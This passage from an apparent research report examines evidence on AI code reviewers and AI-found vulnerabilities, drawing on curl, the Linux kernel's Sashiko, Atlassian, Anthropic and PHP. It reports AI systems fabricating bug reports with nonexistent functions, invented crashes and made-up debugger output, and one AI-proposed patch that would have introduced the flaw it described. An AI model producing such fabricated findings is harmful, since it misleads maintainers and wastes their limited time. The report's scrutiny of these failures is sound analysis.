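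Human reviewers wrote out replacement code in 21 percent of the conversations they started, compared with 57 percent for AI reviewers. They probably do this mainly when the right answer is clear, and otherwise ask a question or describe the problem. Human suggestions that passed on knowledge about the project, such as the new name of a class, had the highest adoption rate, at 75.8 percent. AI reviewers hardly ever made suggestions of this kind.

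To find out why authors passed over AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had drawn a reply.

| Reason the suggestion was not adopted | Share |
|---|---|
| It was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The author fixed the problem differently | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary or already dealt with | 16.4% |
| The author said the problem was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
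| The author preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| The author postponed it, or the reply was unclear | 9.5% |

In about a quarter of these cases, the AI's suggestion led the author to fix the code, but the adoption rate still counts it as a failure. Wrong suggestions were a little more common. The sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered, yet at least 85 percent of the conversations AI reviewers started ended with the first comment.

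Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions made code slightly more complex. They added an average of 0.24 lines of code to a file, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, rose by 0.04 per AI suggestion and fell by 0.06 per human one. At that rate, a file would gain one extra path after more than 20 adopted AI suggestions. That path might be an improvement, since adding a missing check for an empty value fixes a common bug but also creates a new path. The metrics don't measure security holes or how prone the code is to faults.

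### How the tool and the audience affect the response

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), an older study, shows how much adoption depends on the design of the tool. It examined 22,326 comments from 16 AI reviewers that projects can run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. Four of the tools had enough English comments on merged pull requests for a closer analysis, in which language models judged whether later changes to the file addressed each comment. Pull request authors acted on 0.9 to 19.2 percent of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and on 60 percent of human comments in the same projects over the same period.

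The four tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Code authors acted on 12.6 percent of specific, actionable comments from GPT-4, compared with 5.4 percent of those from GPT-3.5. The gap between the best and worst tools was much larger. The best one attached its comments to particular lines and gave the model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities. The most popular one sent the model a short request for a brief review and posted the answer at the end of each file, often with a remark that it couldn't say more without further context.

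Newcomers to a project acted on 16 percent of the AI reviewers' actionable comments, while the most experienced contributors acted on 3 percent. Either the comments contained little that was new to people who knew the code, or those people had stopped reading them.

Code authors also responded more when a developer had asked for the review. With the most popular tool, they acted on 12.8 percent of actionable comments from requested reviews and 6.8 percent from automatic ones. This is consistent with authors responding more to a check they run themselves than to a tool that adds to somebody's queue. However, people who ask for a review may be readier to act on any advice, and only 86 of the comments came from requested reviews.

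A study of a more recent product shows how much the results depend on which comments are counted. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, from 239 projects, but analysed only the 31,073 that a developer had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of these, by changing the code or opening a ticket for later, and rejected 56.3 percent. The other 7.3 percent led to a discussion.

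Developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments about correctness and maintainability at nearly the same rate, 56 to 57 percent, but for different reasons. They rejected 35.8 percent of the comments about correctness as invalid, meaning mistaken, redundant or outside the scope of the change. For comments about maintainability, a clash with the project's own practices was the more common reason.

The other 301,620 comments received no reply. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if developers ignored all of these comments, to 94 percent, if they acted on all of them. Developers also have more reason to reply when they disagree, because those who agree can just fix the code. Acceptance had been rising when the data ended in September 2025. Tantithamthavorn, a co-author of the paper, also works at Atlassian, which sells a competing AI reviewer.

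### Beko and longer waits

Inside a company, researchers can ask developers what they did with each review comment. Beko, a maker of home appliances, gave developers on ten software projects an AI reviewer based on the open-source Qodo PR-Agent and GPT-4. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from the three projects that had used it longest, 1,568 of them with AI reviews. Beko doesn't sell the tool, but several of the researchers work there, one as a manager, so those from outside Beko wrote up the results.

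Beko required developers to label every comment before merging. They marked 73.8 percent of 1,408 AI comments as "resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3 percent as "won't fix". The "resolved" rate is far above the rates in open-source projects, and the commit records cast some doubt on it. About 1,040 comments were marked "resolved", but Cihan and colleagues counted only 88 commits between an AI comment and the first human comment, and 69 after human comments. Even if all 157 commits dealt with AI comments, each would have had to settle six or seven on average. One commit can settle several comments, but the paper acknowledges that some developers may have clicked "resolved" when another label was correct. Compulsory labeling encourages this, because "resolved" is the quickest label to choose without raising questions.

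The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

| Beko project | Before the AI reviewer | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop for business customers | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Enterprise management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

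The projects moved in opposite directions, so the overall average depends partly on how many pull requests each one contributed before and after. Much of the data also comes from the summer, when people were on holiday. In the project that became faster, human comments fell by more than three quarters. The AI may have made those comments unnecessary, or people may have left the reviewing to it. One developer in the survey worried that reviewers would do the latter, assuming the bot would have flagged any other problem.

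Of the 22 developers who answered the survey, 14 thought the tool had slightly improved the code. Their opinion deserves some weight because they knew the code, but they knew no more than anyone else about bugs that hadn't surfaced yet.

### Atlassian and Anthropic on their own products

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the main paper about Atlassian's AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, covers a year of use in more than 1,900 of the company's own repositories. Atlassian sells the tool and employs all eleven authors. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Rovo Dev posted over 54,000 comments. A comment counted as resolved if, in the next commit, the code's author changed the lines it referred to. In one week of July 2025, developers resolved 38.7 percent of AI comments and 44.45 percent of human ones, a much smaller gap than in open-source projects.

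Part of the explanation is that Atlassian filters the tool's comments. It trained a small model on more than 50,000 earlier comments to predict which ones authors would resolve, and the tool posts only those that pass. The filter reduces noise for authors, but it also selects comments by the same measure that the paper then uses to judge them, while human comments are not filtered this way. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that authors resolved 36 to 43 percent of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, and were less likely to resolve comments about design in the same pull request. A filter trained on such data will tend to let through a comment about a misleading name and hold back one about a design flaw that would take a week to fix.

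Atlassian's pull requests with AI comments also closed faster, in a median of 14.35 hours compared with 20.73 hours for those without, a difference of 31 percent. Nobody assigned the comments at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of work. To address this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared weekly medians for the year before the general rollout and the 24 weeks after it, and found a significant drop. They had no comparison group of repositories without the tool, so their estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed at Atlassian in early 2025. Atlassian's marketing article *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* reports a larger reduction of 45 percent.

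Pull requests with AI comments averaged 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45 for those without. The paper treats this as a lighter workload for reviewers, which would be a clear benefit if the AI had made the comments that people were going to make. But the AI probably didn't make most of the missing comments, because when the researchers ran the tool on past pull requests, only 7 percent of them received an AI comment that matched a human one in both place and meaning. Developers might have cleaned up their code before a colleague looked, the changes might have been simpler, or reviewers might have looked less closely, as the people who started from a GPT-4 review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

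Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives figures for the AI reviewer the company sells. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms and rank what remains. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. On Anthropic's own pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, the tool reported something 84 percent of the time, with an average of 7.5 findings. On those under 50 lines, it did so 31 percent of the time, with an average of 0.5. That is more than ten findings per thousand lines in small changes and fewer than eight in large ones. The rate may be lower in large changes because they contain more routine code, but on benchmarks AI reviewers also find a smaller share of the known bugs in large changes.

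According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company adopted the tool. People still decide whether to approve changes. The increase doesn't measure how useful the comments were, but Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often engineers mark anything. At Atlassian, they rarely clicked the buttons for rating comments. Developers using CodeRabbit explicitly rejected 56 percent of the comments they answered, but only 5 percent of all the comments it posted. A company that counted unanswered comments as agreement could describe the same tool as 95 percent accurate.

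### Why an accepted comment is not a prevented defect

Across these deployments, the share of AI comments counted as successful ranges from about 1 percent to over 99 percent. Some of that range is due to better models, but much of it is due to different definitions of success.

| AI reviewer | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GitHub Actions tools | A later change to the file deals with the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
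| AI reviewers in 300 projects | The suggested code is in the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| CodeRabbit | The developer replies and accepts | 36.4% of those with a reply | Not measured |
| Rovo Dev at Atlassian | The author changes the lines in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| Qodo PR-Agent at Beko | The author picks the label "resolved" | 73.8% | Not measured |
| Anthropic's own reviewer | No engineer marks the finding as incorrect | Over 99% | Not given |

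Even a perfect record of which comments authors accepted wouldn't show how many defects an AI reviewer prevented. Suppose the reviewer posts 1,000 comments and authors accept 400. Of those, 160 concern real defects, and the rest concern names, documentation and style. The authors' changes repair 140 of the defects, but tests or a human reviewer would have caught 60 of the 140 anyway, which leaves 80 that would otherwise have escaped. If ten of the 400 edits introduce a new fault that nobody notices, the net benefit is 70 fewer escaped defects. These numbers are invented, but a real team would have to account for each of these steps.

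Acceptance data cannot measure how many of the problems an AI reviewer finds other checks would have caught anyway. The AI usually comments within minutes, before any colleague has looked, so it gets credit even for obvious mistakes that the next person to open the file would have seen. An AI that caught only such mistakes would have an excellent acceptance rate and save people some typing, but the same defects would reach users as before.

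Acceptance rates can also understate the benefit, because a comment counts as a failure if the author fixes the problem a different way, and a warning about data loss counts no more than a remark about formatting.

The acceptance rate also doesn't measure recall, the share of bugs that a reviewer finds. An AI reviewer that posted one correct comment and missed every other bug would have an acceptance rate of 100 percent. Raising the acceptance rate can lower recall, because the easiest way to raise it is to withhold doubtful findings, and some of those concern subtle bugs that people also miss.

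The acceptance rate will probably mean even less as coding agents take over responding to comments. An agent instructed to address all review feedback will accept nearly every comment, right or wrong. A team that tracks the rate for one tool, with one definition, can still use it to notice when the comments have stopped being useful and adjust the settings.

### A trial that would settle the question

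These deployment studies tracked comments, opinions and review times, but not what happened to the code after it was merged. To learn whether AI review reduces the number of defects that reach users, researchers would have to follow merged code for months and compare it with similar code that had no AI review. Meta's randomised trials of AI-written fixes show that a large company can run such an experiment during ordinary work, though those trials measured time, not defects.

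A good study would run the AI reviewer on every change, show its comments to a randomly chosen half of the teams, and store the other half's comments out of sight. Over the next six to twelve months, engineers who didn't know which teams had seen the comments would trace incidents, urgent fixes and reverts to the changes that caused them.

The stored comments would show how many defects AI review could have prevented, which a simple comparison of the two halves would not. Suppose each half merges 2,000 changes, and 200 defects escape from the teams without AI comments, including 120 that the stored comments had flagged. If authors had seen and fixed all 120 and nothing else had changed, only 80 would have escaped. If 110 escape from the teams that did see the comments, AI review has prevented 90 defects. The shortfall of 30 comes from comments that authors ignored, fixes that went wrong and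 reviewers who relaxed because the AI had already checked the code.

Randomising individual changes would be simpler than randomising whole teams, but it could hide the last of these effects. A reviewer who sees AI comments on every other change may become less careful with all of them, or may take extra care when the comments are missing. A whole team can settle into working with or without the tool. But changes within a team resemble one another, so the trial would need more than the 720 per group estimated earlier for independent changes. If each team contributes 100 changes and the correlation within teams is a modest 0.02, the number triples to about 2,150, or 22 teams in each group. Atlassian's comparison of closing times alone used more than 86,000 pull requests, so the size of the trial shouldn't be an obstacle.

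Withholding warnings raises an ethical problem. If the AI finds a security flaw that would expose customers' data, the company can't leave the warning in a hidden file for a year. The trial could release the most serious warnings to everyone and study the rest, but it would then reveal less about the defects that matter most. Like the trial of author-side checks proposed earlier, it would also need a count of the changes each team submits.

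Anthropic and Atlassian are best placed to run the trial because they have the tools, the code and the engineers, but they also sell the product, so a disappointing result would cost them money. A large customer that pays for AI review on every pull request has more reason to run the trial. But AI review already covers most changes there, as it does at the company that doubled its output, so a trial would have to take the tool away from teams that are used to it.

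A cheaper study could use Zhong and colleagues' existing data on 1.02 million pull requests. Tracing bug fixes back to their source, as Yang and colleagues did for their benchmark, would let it measure actual faults instead of review smells. The result would be suggestive at best, because projects chose which changes the AI reviewed and the tracing is sometimes wrong.

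## AI-found bugs and AI-written patches sent to open-source projects

Many open-source projects publish the bug reports they receive and what came of them, which companies rarely do. These records show what happens after AI finds a bug in software already in use. The projects with the best records are unusually prominent and carefully maintained, so these cases can show what is possible but not how common it is.

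The fullest record comes from curl, where the developers and outsiders both use AI to look for bugs.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

For years curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. In a 2025 post under the handle bagder, Stenberg counted 520 reports in the bounty's first six years. The project confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities and 104 as ordinary bugs, and marked only 11 as "AI slop".

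Bogus AI-written bug reports soon multiplied. One report described in Stenberg's slides cited a function that did not exist, a crash that never happened and made-up debugger output. Asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public all failed to stop such reports. A bounty encourages them, because the sender loses only a few minutes if the report is wrong and may earn money if it is right.

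The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026, and briefly left HackerOne, the service it used to receive reports. After it returned in March, reports of invented flaws almost stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all involved AI. Yet 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as in 2024.

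Better models are probably the main cause of this trend, because developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in an informal poll by Stenberg. Ending the payments may also have discouraged people who were only guessing.

### Useful findings in the middle of the flood

curl's developers were receiving valuable AI findings even while the slop was getting worse. According to *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025), the first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report came from a team at Google in August 2025. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes, although curl's developers already ran several conventional analysers and dealt with every warning.

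Conventional analysers have to build the program first, and curl can be built in too many ways for anyone to analyse them all. The AI tools read all the source code without building it. They also compared the code with its comments and with the rules of the network protocols it implements. One fault they found had gone unnoticed for over a decade. Because the tools rely on comments, an outdated one can cause a false alarm.

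Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle brought the total to 809 issues. In the October 17, 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that about 15 percent were real problems that curl's developers fixed. He guessed that the easy fixes were mostly done.

That guess proved premature. A year later, Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credited Aisle with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person had found. He also praised the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. Aisle's employees had written several dozen of the changes merged into curl, so they had also done part of the repair work.

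An AI scan that finds no problems in code is weak evidence that there are none. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that in August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no more problems to report in curl. Aisle's system then produced 29 reports, six of which became CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The article is also an advertisement for Aisle, but Anthropic's later work supports the point. By early October, Anthropic had reported a flaw that curl's developers rated "high", the first with that rating since 2023.

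Stenberg's view of AI reviewers changed over the same period. In October 2025, he found Copilot's reviews of pull requests "mostly underwhelming" and didn't use them. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (May 2026), he wrote that AI reviewers from two companies were working alongside human ones and that "our merges would be worse without them". By then, AI analysers had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months.

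### Real bugs that hardly matter

In late October 2026, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. The first batch of reports, delivered on November 5, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that curl's developers confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last report was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

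| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 | 15% | 35% |
| Lists from Rogers and Aisle, autumn 2025 | 809 | Not given | About 15% |
| Other reports in 2026 | Not given | 15–16% in April | About 58% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 91% |

The 58 percent adds April's share of vulnerabilities to the 43 percent of reports that, on average, described ordinary bugs earlier in 2026.

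Reports are no more likely to be confirmed as vulnerabilities than they were before AI, but a much larger share now describes a real problem. The 2025 lists are an exception, partly because they were raw output and partly because curl's developers decided many of the minor issues weren't worth fixing.

The confirmed share also depends on what the project counts as a vulnerability. Curl's developers have been raising their standard for a "low" severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more than 11 percent of the same 45 reports a year earlier. The share also varies a good deal between small batches. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl in June, apparently with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. One had been confirmed as a vulnerability by *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026. In the week to November 21, curl received eight reports and confirmed none.

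Even if the share of reports that are confirmed stays steady, maintainers' work grows with the number of reports. During the bounty's first six years, curl confirmed an average of 13 vulnerabilities and dealt with about 74 other reports a year. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day. At a 15 percent confirmation rate, one a day comes to about 55 vulnerabilities and 310 other reports a year, roughly four times as many of each as before.

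Many of the new findings are bugs that no user has run into. AI tools test strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and the people running them tend to call any discrepancy a vulnerability. Fixing these bugs improves curl slightly, but Stenberg is reconsidering whether to stay in Anthropic's programme if the findings remain so trivial.

### What separated useful reports from useless ones

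After more than a thousand vulnerability reports, Stenberg wrote *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), a guide for people who send them. He asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words, a reproducer and a patch.

A reproducer is a small program or script that triggers the reported fault. Maintainers can run it to check the claim and later turn it into a test. Reproducers are effective at filtering out invented flaws, because a model can make up a debugger session but can't supply a working program that triggers a nonexistent fault. AI now makes reproducers easy to produce. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), this once complicated job now takes "just a prompt or two".

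A reproducer shows that a fault exists, but judging whether the fault matters requires knowing how people use the software and what its developers promise in the documentation. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though human reporters often get this wrong too. A reporter who can't explain the problem and its consequences in a few sentences probably hasn't understood it, and the maintainers then have to work it out from several hundred lines of AI-written text.

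Proposed patches are of limited help to maintainers. A few of the patches in Anthropic's batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Developers spend most of their time assessing the report, and the fix is usually quick once they have confirmed the problem. A reporter who has already assessed the bug carefully therefore saves them more time than one who attaches an untested patch.

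Filtering therefore matters most. In the pilot by GitHub and Microsoft described earlier, researchers discarded most of the false alarms before any maintainer saw them. Anthropic's scan produced few false alarms, but curl's developers still had to work out which reports were serious and which were trivial. Stenberg turned the reports into 45 separate GitHub issues with "a little scripting and lots of manual fiddling", and spread them over several days to spare the team. Curl had, however, asked for the scan and can leave the programme.

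AI-written patches have followed a similar course. The number of pull requests to curl made partly with AI rose steeply in autumn 2026. *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 reports uneven quality and long AI-written explanations, and suggests that some contributors may not understand the changes their agents produced. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

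AI-assisted contributions have also helped curl. By late November 2026, the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year, and *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 notes that many of them had AI assistance. Some of the newcomers submit fixes for bugs that other people's AI tools reported. AI now helps find bugs, fix them and review the fixes, but a maintainer still reads and approves every change, and Stenberg spends more time on that than before.

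### AI review of Linux kernel patches

In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, AI reviews code earlier, before it is merged. Kernel developers usually send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists instead of opening pull requests. In March 2026, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main list and several others. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gushchin's employer, Google, pays for the computing.

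According to its documentation, Sashiko follows a special procedure for each review and uses prompts written specifically for the kernel. The prompts build on earlier ones by the developer Chris Mason, but Gushchin's team has since changed the implementation considerably.

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the change that caused it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering them further, and Sashiko found 53 percent of them. The news item *The Sashiko patch-review system* quotes Gushchin as replying to anyone unimpressed by that figure that human reviewers had missed all of the bugs. That follows from how Gushchin chose them, because a bug that a reviewer catches before the merge never needs a "Fixes:" line. The test therefore can't show whether Sashiko is better than a human reviewer.

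Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the 53 percent that Sashiko found is the share of missed bugs that AI review could have caught. If developers fixed everything Sashiko found and human review stayed as careful as before, the kernel could merge about 2.1 times as many changes before the number of missed bugs returned to its old level.

Both conditions are optimistic. The sample also contains only bugs that somebody has noticed, and Gushchin was testing a system he developed. But the result is consistent with CRBugBench's figures for bugs that had escaped review.

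The evidence on false alarms is thinner. In the news article *Sashiko*, the developers put the rate "well within 20 percent range" based on limited manual checks, and add that most of the doubtful cases are a grey area. The 20 percent could be a share of warnings or a share of sound patches, and the difference matters to maintainers. If one warning in five is wrong, the reviews are very good. If Sashiko wrongly flags one sound patch in five, and 5 percent of patches contain a bug, then 1,000 patches would produce about 27 correct warnings and 190 false ones. The first reading seems more likely, since the developers were apparently checking Sashiko's reviews, but a published count of the warnings they checked would settle the question.

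A developer can accept AI for checking code without accepting it for writing code. In October 2025, when Stenberg was praising AI analysers, he had used AI to write code only in small experiments and had not found it productive. A developer can discard a mistaken warning, but mistaken code stays in the program until somebody notices it. Gushchin accepts AI for both, at least outside the kernel, and had Gemini's coding tool write most of Sashiko.

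### Serious faults in Firefox and PHP

Most of what AI has found in curl is minor, but other widely used software has had larger batches of fixes. Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. He presents these figures as part of the wave of AI-found bugs, and Firefox developers are among those who have described a surge of good AI-assisted reports. But the totals don't separate AI findings from others or give their severity, so they are better evidence of how much repair work browser developers faced than of how many dangerous faults AI found.

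The PHP case is clearer. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) says security researchers reported the flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. Both flaws were in code that people had already reviewed, released and installed, so AI checking found serious faults that earlier checks had missed.

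*PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Website owners had to install the new version of PHP quickly. Stenberg upgraded it on his blog during a week when curl was receiving about ten vulnerability reports a day.

These bugs existed before anyone used AI to look for them, so finding them doesn't show that AI-written code is getting safer. Finding bugs in old code and checking new changes both reduce the number of faults users face, but a project could find many old bugs while its new code got worse.

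### What a valid finding costs

For each vulnerability it confirms, curl's security team agrees on a severity with the reporter, writes or corrects a patch, and works out which versions contain the fault. It then writes a public advisory to release with the fix. Assessing a claim usually involves several people, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The team had seven members at the time.

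Because of the serious flaw that Anthropic found, curl's developers moved their October release forward and had six weeks to prepare it instead of the usual eight. They disclosed 24 vulnerabilities with the release. They also maintain three older versions for users who can't upgrade, and *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026 reports 55 separate patches for those versions alone.

Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, so after each vulnerability is published, security teams around the world have to check their systems and install updates. Stenberg gives this as a reason not to publish vulnerabilities that could hardly ever cause harm. AI has made finding vulnerabilities much cheaper but hasn't reduced the work that follows. The slides cite an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings.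 Assessing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000 in labour, not including fixes.

Handling vulnerability reports also takes time from other improvements. Curl's developers stopped accepting them for the whole of July 2026 and worked instead on waiting pull requests, gaps in the documentation and neglected parts of the code (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). They expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of August 7, 2026. The pause seems to have done little harm, though attackers could have found a vulnerability during it without anyone knowing.

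When curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers run the published fixes through their AI models to look for omissions and similar mistakes nearby. This can catch an incomplete fix, but only after its release, and every new finding starts the process again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, gives this as one reason the project now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public. More people can then share the work and examine a fix before it ships, but attackers also learn of the minor flaws a little earlier.

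Patching in a hurry is risky because an update can break a working system. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that, after a string of outages that month, the US director of national intelligence attributed one at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

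The curl developers have begun to postpone work on minor flaws. In early December, they had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with their next release and 43 patches to prepare for older versions when they received another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity. *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 reports that, with the release four days away, they decided not to look at any of the new findings until it was out.

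## How review processes are changing

Reviewers at large companies also have more to read than they can manage, and many have changed what they look for. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one such company and then surveyed 2,590 more in summer 2026. Of the 322 who compared their reviews with those they did before AI, 71 percent agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed.

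Some interviewees welcomed concentrating on design, because AI fixes small faults before they open the code, but others have no choice. Among respondents, 47 percent said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common, while 19 percent said they had become rarer. A reviewer who concentrates on design may be making good use of the time AI saves, or may have stopped reading individual lines because there are too many.

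Most respondents said AI improved the quality (78 percent) and speed (68 percent) of their reviews, while 4 percent reported worse quality and 11 percent slower reviews. Yet those who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try AI. The comparison is weak, since 82 percent had used AI for review and only 1 percent had no experience of it. Still, it does not support the idea that adopting an AI reviewer is enough to clear the queue.

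These findings are all perceptions. Most of the 28,130 developers the researchers emailed didn't respond; 9 percent gave usable answers, and 6 percent finished the survey. Developers with strong feelings about review or AI may have been more likely to reply. The interviews and the survey also disagree in places. Interviewees complained of authors who ignored comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents more often said these problems had become rarer than more common. Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so much of the trouble may fall on a small group.

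Survey respondents also picked up to two remedies that had helped most, choosing from those they had used or seen in use. This method favours common remedies, so the last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two | Top two, as a share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% | 66% |
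| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Authors say how they made the change, including any AI use | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

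Self-review ranks first overall, but explaining the change does at least as well among people who have tried it, and training does even better among those who have tried it. The figures in the last column are rough, because anyone who knew only two remedies could easily have picked both.

In two other surveys, people still read AI-written code but were less sure of it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52 percent said they would probably accept a person's change and 20 percent an AI-written one. For minor cleanup, the figures were 86 and 74 percent. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

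*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26 percent were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as human-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if human review looks overstretched, though the other two surveys found similar strain.

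### AI review before submission

Newman and colleagues recommend that teams require developers to put their code through rounds of AI review before a person looks at it. One engineering manager they interviewed asks everybody to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then asks an AI the same questions to check whether they did.

The best field data come from ARCTIC, Meta's self-review system. *From Code Review to Code Critique* reports that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change. But engineers reverted 0.33 percent of those changes, compared with 0.17 percent of standard ones. The system is meant to pass changes that look safe, so a lower revert rate than that of standard changes would have been more reassuring.

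The difference may still be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many changes authors self-reviewed, and only 78 authors a week were completing the process. Meta would need about 6,500 self-reviewed changes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size. ARCTIC also let many changes skip review by a colleague before the merge, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of adding self-review to a colleague's review.

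The main objection to self-review with AI is that an author who misunderstood the task will probably judge the AI's comments by the same misunderstanding. An author can also tell an agent to accept every comment, then submit the result without reading it. Self-review seems well suited to removing ordinary mistakes before a colleague reads the change, but it is a poor reason to skip that review.

### Evidence attached to the pull request

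Reviewers can check a change faster if it arrives with proof that it works. Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that developers who leave out such evidence are "just moving work downstream".

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that 67 percent of reviewers want an AI-written pull request to pass its automated checks before they start, and 65 percent put off reading one with a vague AI-generated description. A third of the substantive suggestions for team rules were to require evidence suited to the particular risk, such as a plan for undoing a database change, or screen reader results for a change meant to help blind users.

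AI can produce evidence about a change, such as its description, as easily as it produces code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47 percent said descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer, and 20 percent said they had become more common. Yet 49 percent said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26 percent said this happened less often. Descriptions have improved while authors' understanding seems to have declined, as one would expect if agents now write many of the descriptions.

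Evidence that a reviewer can rerun is harder to fake. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows at least that the change had an effect. The test can still repeat the author's mistake, as the one for the €50 delivery fee did. None of these surveys measured whether attaching evidence reduces escaped defects.

### Limits on size and number

Very large pull requests were the most frequent complaint in Newman and colleagues' survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said the changes they reviewed were too big at least half the time. Human and AI reviewers both miss more in large changes, which is a good reason to block such changes.

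Limiting only the size of pull requests encourages authors to split one change into several that depend on each other. One interviewee's team already had so many interdependent pull requests open that nobody could predict what merging one would do. If only the number of open pull requests is limited, authors put more into each. The two limits work better together, and curl's cap of two open pull requests per contributor shows that even a busy volunteer project can enforce a limit on number.

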